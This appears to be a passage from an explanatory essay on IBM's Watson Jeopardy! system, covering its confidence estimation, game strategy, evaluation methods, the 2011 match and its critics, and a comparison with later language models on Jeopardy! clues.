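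Precision@70, the precision on the 70 percent of clues about which Watson is most confident, rose by 5.9 points. That is about four more correct answers on the 70 clues out of 100 that Watson would choose to answer. Nearly all of the 4.5 additional correct answers per 100 clues were therefore on clues it would attempt in a game.

All the versions in this test used the same scorers, so the gain comes from combining their scores better. The test doesn't measure how much Watson benefited from having many scorers. It also doesn't measure how much better learned weights are than a simple average, because even the baseline learned its weights from data.

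### Evidence profiles

A person can learn very little from a list of weights and scores for 550 features. DeepQA can group the features into a few broad kinds of evidence and show the strength of each for a given candidate. Ferrucci and colleagues call this an *evidence profile*.

"Building Watson" gives the example of the clue "Chile shares its longest land border with this country". A simple search favors Bolivia, because news reports often mentioned its border dispute with Chile. The evidence profile shows that Bolivia scores well on popularity, but Argentina, the right answer, has stronger support from location, text passages and the reliability of the sources. A developer can use the profile to see why Watson chose Argentina or, when Watson gets a clue wrong, which kind of evidence led to the error.

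The profile does not give a chain of reasoning. The Chile clue depends on the word "longest", but readers can't tell from a high location score whether Watson compared the lengths of the two borders. Argentina could score high just because it borders Chile, as Bolivia does.

Eric Brown, another of the paper's authors, said in Dice Insights' *IBM Making Watson Show Its (Medical) Work* (2013) that knowing how Watson reached an answer had not been critical on *Jeopardy!*, but that doctors would want to know its sources and the inferences it had made. IBM built a separate system to show doctors this information. *WatsonPaths* (Lally, Bagchi and colleagues, 2017) describes how the system divides a medical case into smaller facts, asks Watson questions about them, and links the answers in a graph from which it calculates a conclusion.

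### Ordering and calibration

Confidence can be used to rank answers, so that the system answers the clues it is most likely to get right. It can also serve as the probability that an answer is correct. A system can be good at one of these and bad at the other. Its probabilities are well *calibrated* if, for example, about 70 percent of the answers to which it gives a confidence of 0.7 are correct.

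Halving every one of Watson's confidences would not change their order or the curve of precision against percent answered. But no confidence would exceed 0.5, so a player who buzzes only above 0.5 would never buzz. Conversely, a system that gets 40 percent of clues right and assigns a confidence of 0.4 to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidences give no basis for choosing which clues to skip.

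The precision curves in "Building Watson" and the tests by Gondek and colleagues measure only how well confidence orders answers. On calibration, Tesauro and colleagues report that Watson tended to be slightly overconfident when its confidence was around 0.5. One possible cause is that training gave wrong candidates half weight, which made right answers look more common than they are and so raised confidence.

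### Using confidence in the game

Sometimes Watson needs a probability before it has even seen the clue. Three clues in each game are *Daily Doubles*. The player who finds one must bet on it before reading it, and nobody else may answer. Watson estimated its chance of success from its record on earlier clues in the same category. Then it compared the possible bets using this formula:

chance of winning the game = p × V(score + bet) + (1 − p) × V(score − bet)

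Here p is the estimated chance of answering correctly, and V is the chance of winning from the resulting position. A neural network trained on millions of simulated games supplied V.

In one practice game, Watson had $11,000 and its opponents had $4,200 each. It had answered all four earlier clues in the category correctly, so it estimated a 75 percent chance of answering the Daily Double correctly. Under the formula, the best bet was about $9,300; at 45 percent, it would have been the minimum of $5. The team had added limits on risk, and Watson bet $6,700. In simulations, using these category-based estimates instead of one fixed value raised Watson's share of games won from 64 to 67 percent. All the strategy improvements together, including better betting and finding the Daily Doubles faster, raised it from 50 to 70 percent.

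On ordinary clues, Watson has to decide whether to buzz. Its default threshold was close to 0.5, the break-even point if one ignores the opponents. But staying silent also has a cost, because it gives the opponents a better chance to score. Let G be the increase in a player's chance of winning the game after a correct answer, and L the decrease if the player leaves the clue to the others. A wrong answer costs G and still leaves the clue to the others, so it costs about G + L in total. Buzzing is then worthwhile when

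c × G − (1 − c) × (G + L) ≥ −L, which simplifies to c ≥ G / (2G + L)

For an average human contestant early in a game, Tesauro and colleagues estimated G at 3.25 percentage points and L at about 0.9 on a $1,000 clue, which put the threshold at about 0.44. The threshold was 0.42 for an easier $200 clue, because opponents are more likely to know the answer. Many of the former contestants who played practice games against Watson thought even 0.5 was too low.

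The team kept Watson's default near 0.5 anyway, partly because Watson was slightly overconfident and partly because its wrong answers sometimes pointed opponents to the right one. If a clue asks for a university in New Jersey and "Princeton" is wrong, the next player can be fairly sure the answer is Rutgers.

A human player should be more careful after an opponent answers wrongly, because people are more likely to miss a clue that someone else has missed. On the $1,000 clue, the confidence threshold for answering rose to about 0.67 after one wrong answer and 0.78 after two. The threshold stayed close to 0.5 when Tesauro and colleagues assumed that the players' mistakes were unrelated, as they assumed for Watson and its human opponents.

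Near the end of a game, the players' scores can matter far more than Watson's confidence in deciding whether it should answer. In the final round a player can at most double their money, so a leader with more than twice the second player's score is certain to win by betting sensibly. In one practice game, Watson had $28,000 before the last ordinary clue, worth $800, and its opponents had $13,500 and $12,800. A correct answer would have guaranteed a win. A wrong answer would have left Watson with $27,200, still more than twice $13,500, so the second player would have needed to answer the clue correctly to stay in contention whether Watson answered wrongly or stayed silent. Because Watson had nothing to lose by answering, its confidence threshold fell to zero.

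Tesauro and colleagues also calculated the confidence threshold for a last clue worth $2,000, with the opponents at $13,000 and $6,600. If Watson has slightly less than $13,000, it should buzz when its confidence is at least 0.12, because a correct answer would put it in the lead. If it has slightly more than $13,000, it already leads and should buzz only when its confidence is at least 0.65. With $23,000, it should not buzz at any confidence, because even a correct answer would bring it only to $25,000, less than twice the second player's score.

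## Results, reception and comparison with later systems

Ferrucci and colleagues show Watson's progress with a precision curve for each version of the system. Gallagher (2015), in *Empirical methods in an open domain question answering system*, puts the accuracy of the first version, from December 2007, at about 30 percent and that of the April 2010 version at 68 percent. The adapted PIQUANT had reached 13 percent.

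On the 70 percent of clues about which it was most confident, Watson's precision rose from about 70 percent at the end of 2008 to about 85 percent in 2010. This raised its correct answers per 100 clues from 49 to almost 60, above the team's target of 56 for competing with champions. The team measured precision on blind test sets, which were clues kept out of development and training. The sets had 12,000 clues in 2008 and more than 2,000 for the later results, so chance can't explain a gain of 15 percentage points.

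"Building Watson" says in its abstract that Watson had reached "human expert levels", but this depends on which experts it is compared with. Watson's performance curve now ran through the cloud of past game winners but remained below the champions' estimated level of 89 percent precision on 80 percent of clues. The body of the paper is more cautious than the abstract, acknowledging that precision, confidence and speed all had to improve before Watson could compete with grand champions, and that progress had slowed because the remaining errors were very hard to fix or affected few clues.

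"Building Watson" also reports that Watson was winning 64 percent of its practice games. Tesauro and colleagues later gave the record as 47 wins in 73 games, played between October 2009 and March 2010 against people who had mostly appeared on the show once or twice. The clues came from episodes taped but not yet broadcast. In the fall of 2010 an improved Watson won 39 of 55 games (71 percent) against finalists and semifinalists from the show's Tournament of Champions.

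These wins reflect buzzer speed as well as question answering, so Watson could beat people who knew more answers than it did. The team estimated that when all three players wanted to answer, Watson won the race to the buzzer about 80 percent of the time against average contestants and 73 percent against champions. Three equally fast players would each win a third of these races.

### Testing every change on the whole system

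Brown, Epstein and colleagues (2013), in *Tools and Methods for Building Watson*, describe the routine behind the team's thousands of experiments. Researchers ran the current system on thousands of clues, sorted its errors into groups, and estimated how much accuracy would rise if they fixed every error in a group, which they called the *headroom*. If the headroom was large enough, a small group of researchers proposed a solution and built a quick prototype. With few exceptions, a new component counted as a success only if it improved the whole system's results.

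The knight in *Ivanhoe* is disinherited by his father for loving Rowena, who was the answer to one clue. The clue referred to her only as "her" but also contained "his", so a program could easily look for a man instead. The headroom study found that such clues were extremely rare, although they had seemed likely to be a common source of errors, and the team moved on.

To decide whether a change had helped, the team compared the old and new versions on the same clues using McNemar's test, which considers only the clues that one version got right and the other got wrong. Suppose a new version corrects 60 answers out of 3,500 and spoils 40. The net gain is 20 answers, or about 0.6 percentage points. The test statistic is

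(60 − 40)² / (60 + 40) = 4,

which is just above 3.84, the usual cutoff for a result that chance would produce less than 5 percent of the time. Brown and colleagues write that differences below half a point were rarely significant on test sets of this size.

This became a problem as Watson grew. Removing all 50 evidence scorers lowered the full system's accuracy on 3,508 unseen clues from 71.1 percent to 50.0 percent. Removing any single scorer lowered it by less than 1 percentage point, and usually made no measurable difference. Removing all 16 scorers that check an answer's type lowered it by nearly 5 points, but putting back just the best of them recovered 3. The scorers overlapped so much that the others could largely make up for a missing one.

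If the team had judged each scorer strictly by its effect on the full system, it could therefore have rejected nearly all of them, one at a time. So the team also tested scorers in a stripped-down Watson with only one simple type checker, where many individual components added 2 to 5 points.

With thousands of experiments, the team also risked keeping changes that raised the test score only because they happened to suit those test clues. The results on unaired episodes are reassuring because nobody could have tuned Watson to them.

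### Adapting DeepQA to TREC

The paper's claim that DeepQA can be adapted to other tasks is based on an experiment with the older TREC questions. In mid-2008 the team tried DeepQA on them without changes, and it answered about 35 percent correctly, which was hardly better than PIQUANT, the system it had replaced.

IBM and Carnegie Mellon then added some programs from PIQUANT and OpenEphyra to DeepQA. These programs recognized the answer types common in TREC questions and found candidates of those types in the texts. The work took a few weeks, and nobody had to reconcile the programs' different lists of types. The team also retrained the ranking model on TREC questions. Accuracy rose to more than 60 percent, while both older systems had scored below 50 percent.

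Ferrucci and colleagues present this as how an extensible system should behave, and it is good evidence that DeepQA could use other people's components. But the experiment changed the components and the ranking model together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Part of the adapted system's success also came from programs that earlier teams had tuned for TREC.

When the team repeated the experiment in 2010, DeepQA's accuracy on TREC questions rose from 51 percent before adaptation to 67 percent after it. The 51 percent may be the better evidence of generality, because accuracy before adaptation had risen by 16 points in two years of work aimed mainly at *Jeopardy!*. Some of what the team had built for quiz clues evidently also worked on plainly worded questions. Still, both tasks require short factual answers that can be found in text, so success on TREC is weak evidence of how DeepQA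 would perform on a task such as diagnosing a patient.

### A student version of Watson

IBM's papers explained DeepQA's design in enough detail for others to try building it. Students at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte tried, using some lecture material from IBM, and called their open-source system Watsonsim. *Watsonsim* (Gallagher, Zadrozny and colleagues, 2014) reports that the system answered 187 of 1,000 clues correctly after one semester, even though it could use Microsoft's search engine Bing.

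Watsonsim was weaker than Watson both at finding answers and at choosing between them. The right answer was among its candidates for 49.7 percent of clues, compared with 87 percent for the finished Watson. When the right answer was among the candidates, Watsonsim ranked it first 38 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for Watson.

The students also found that a wider search can lower accuracy. They added candidates from Wikipedia's redirects, which are alternative titles that lead to an article. This raised the share of clues with the right answer among the candidates from 22 to 28 percent, but accuracy fell from 12 to 6 percent because the scorers were not good enough to pick the right answer out of the many added wrong ones.

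By 2015, after two years, 17 contributors and more than 5,600 experiments, Watsonsim had reached 41 percent. Gallagher found that no single feature helped much by itself, but that all of them together did noticeably better, which independently supports DeepQA's approach. But Watson reached 50 percent even without its evidence scorers, which was better than Watsonsim did with all of its own. Much of Watson's advantage must therefore have come from its texts and its search, which the IBM team had improved over several years. About two dozen IBM researchers wrote more than 500,000 lines of code for the final system, so copying the architecture was only a small part of the work needed to match it.

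### The 2011 match

In February 2011, Watson played a televised two-game match against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600.

Watson's best-known mistake came in the Final Jeopardy! round of the first game. The category was U.S. Cities, and the clue described a city whose largest airport is named after a World War II hero and whose second-largest is named after a World War II battle. The answer was Chicago, but Watson wrote "Toronto", followed by five question marks.

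Ferrucci explained the error in a talk to nearly 2,000 computer scientists that June, which Gianchandani (2011) summarized in *Watson's Lead Developer*. Watson had learned from old clues that the category is an unreliable guide to the type of answer, so it didn't reject a Canadian city. The team had tried strict rules earlier. After Watson repeatedly failed to name a month in the category "Months of the Year", they limited it to the usual twelve, and it then missed a clue about the ninth month of the Muslim calendar (Ramadan).

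Watson's confidence was 14 percent for Toronto, against 11 percent for Chicago and 10 percent for Omaha. On an ordinary clue it would not have buzzed in, but in the final round everyone must answer. The mistake cost it $947. Players bet after seeing the category but before seeing the clue, so low confidence in "Toronto" can't have been the reason for the small bet.

In Life Stories' *David Ferrucci Interview* (2024), Ferrucci recalled that Watson had a 25 to 30 percent chance of losing the match. This fits the practice games of fall 2010, in which Watson did not win 16 of 55, or 29 percent. He had worried that a loss would make people think the project had failed, even though Watson had already shown that it could beat champions. The victory, likewise, is much weaker evidence of Watson's ability than the practice games and blind tests, because the televised match was only two games.

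### Praise and criticism

Gianchandani, writing for a group that promotes long-term computing research, called the match a brilliant success. Ferrucci told the same June audience that the gains extended beyond the game. Several of Watson's components, including those that analyze questions and extract relations, had exceeded the best published results on standard measures when his team tested them separately.

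The philosopher John Searle objected that Watson understood nothing. His 2011 Wall Street Journal article, which Warthen quotes in *Just FYI*, applied his Chinese room argument to Watson. Searle imagines himself in a locked room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. By following the rules, he could give correct answers in Chinese without knowing a word of the language. He argues that a computer also only follows rules for handling symbols, so correct answers don't show that it understands them. Kelly and Dreyfus (2011) took a similar position in *Watson Still Can't Think*.

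One of Watson's errors in the match seems to illustrate the point. A clue asked for the anatomical oddity of George Eyser, an American gymnast who won a gold medal in 1904. Watson answered "leg", which was the relevant body part, but didn't say that Eyser was missing one. Searle's argument would apply equally, however, to a machine that got every clue right.

A common reply to Searle is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole room, including the rule book and symbols, might understand Chinese even if he does not. Searle answers that he could memorize the rule book, do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese. Jennings felt that his own brain was doing more or less what Watson did when it decided whether to buzz.

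Little in "Building Watson" depends on whether Watson understands language. The paper uses words like "understand", but its claims concern precision, confidence and speed, which researchers can measure without settling what understanding is. IBM's *Watson, 'Jeopardy!' champion* quotes Ferrucci as saying that the aim was not to model the human brain. The philosophical objection has more force against anyone who took the victory as proof that a machine could think. Ferrucci said in 2024 that Watson "was being talked about as something more than it was". He described it as the most advanced open-domain question-answering system of its time.

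Later publicity about Watson in medicine went far beyond the paper. "Building Watson" mentions medicine twice, once as a possible field of use and once, with enterprise search and gaming, as a problem to which the team had begun adapting DeepQA, but it reports no medical results. Reactor's *Why Watson on Jeopardy Is AI's Moon Landing Moment* had already expressed doubt about IBM's medical plans, because researchers had long applied statistical reasoning to diagnosis. WatsonPaths, the medical research system described earlier, did build on DeepQA by sending its questions to Watson. But IBM later used the Watson name for many other things. Its own history of Watson includes local weather forecasts and a computer vision service that analyzed satellite images, neither of which a system that searches texts for answers can provide by itself. The Watson name on a health product therefore doesn't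 by itself show that the product used DeepQA, and the product's success or failure is weak evidence about the paper's claims.

### Comparison with language models

A language model learns to predict text by training on a very large amount of it, and can then answer questions without searching any documents. In *An analysis of Watson vs. BARD vs. ChatGPT*, O'Leary gave two language models, Bard and ChatGPT, clues from the 2011 match. Both were about as accurate as Watson on the clues for which Watson's confidence had been high, but both sometimes gave conflicting answers when O'Leary repeated a question.

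Noever and McKee (2026), in *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge*, ran a much larger test. They gave 529,939 clues from 41 seasons of the show to Qwen2.5-14B, an open model that fits in a 9-gigabyte file. It answered 67.0 percent correctly in about 4.6 hours on a single graphics processor. They also tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on two random samples of 300 clues.

| System | Clues | Accuracy when it must answer, in percent |
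|---|---|---|
| Watson (Noever and McKee, citing O'Leary) | 2011 match | 75.4 |
| Watson (Brown and colleagues) | 3,508 unseen clues | 71.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (Noever and McKee) | 529,939 clues, 1984–2025 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (Noever and McKee) | 8,950 clues from 2025 onward | 65.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Noever and McKee) | 300 clues from all seasons | 96.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Noever and McKee) | 300 clues from 2025 onward | 95.0 |

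Noever and McKee compare the models with Watson's 75.4 percent, but a two-game match has at most 122 clues, so chance could easily have moved that figure by several points. The 71.1 percent is a firmer basis for comparison. The small model comes close to that figure and may match it, because the scoring program rejected some correct answers with unexpected wording. Noever and McKee estimate that a more flexible judge would add 3 to 5 points. Opus 4.8 is far ahead of both.

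The clues from 2025 onward test whether the models had memorized old clues and answers. Qwen2.5-14B could not have seen these clues in training, and it lost only two points. The result for Opus 4.8 is less conclusive because the researchers used Qwen's training cutoff to divide the clues for both models, and Opus 4.8 is newer and may have seen some of the later ones.

IBM's blind tests and practice games show that Watson could answer clues it had never seen, including practice clues that had not been broadcast. Noever and McKee, who did not run Watson on any clues, are therefore wrong that it "by construction scores zero" on clues that appeared after it was built. Watson's texts were fixed, so it could not have known about events after the team collected them. But the same is true of a language model used without web search, and Qwen's small loss of accuracy suggests that most new clues ask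 about old facts. Watson would probably have lost some accuracy on clues from 2025, but far from all of it.

These tests also don't measure how well a model can tell when it is likely to be wrong, because Noever and McKee made the models answer every clue. The DeepQA team spent much of its effort on this skill. If Qwen answered only the 70 percent of clues about which it was most confident, its precision could be anywhere from 67 percent, if its confidence estimates were useless, to 96 percent, if they were perfect. Watson's 85 percent in 2010 falls within that range, so the tests don't show whether Qwen or Watson would be the better player.

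Opus 4.8 has little need to skip clues in *Jeopardy!* It could answer every one and still be more precise than the grand champions, who are right on about 91.5 percent of the clues they choose to attempt. It would make so few errors that *Jeopardy!* clues are no longer a good test of whether such a model abstains when it should.
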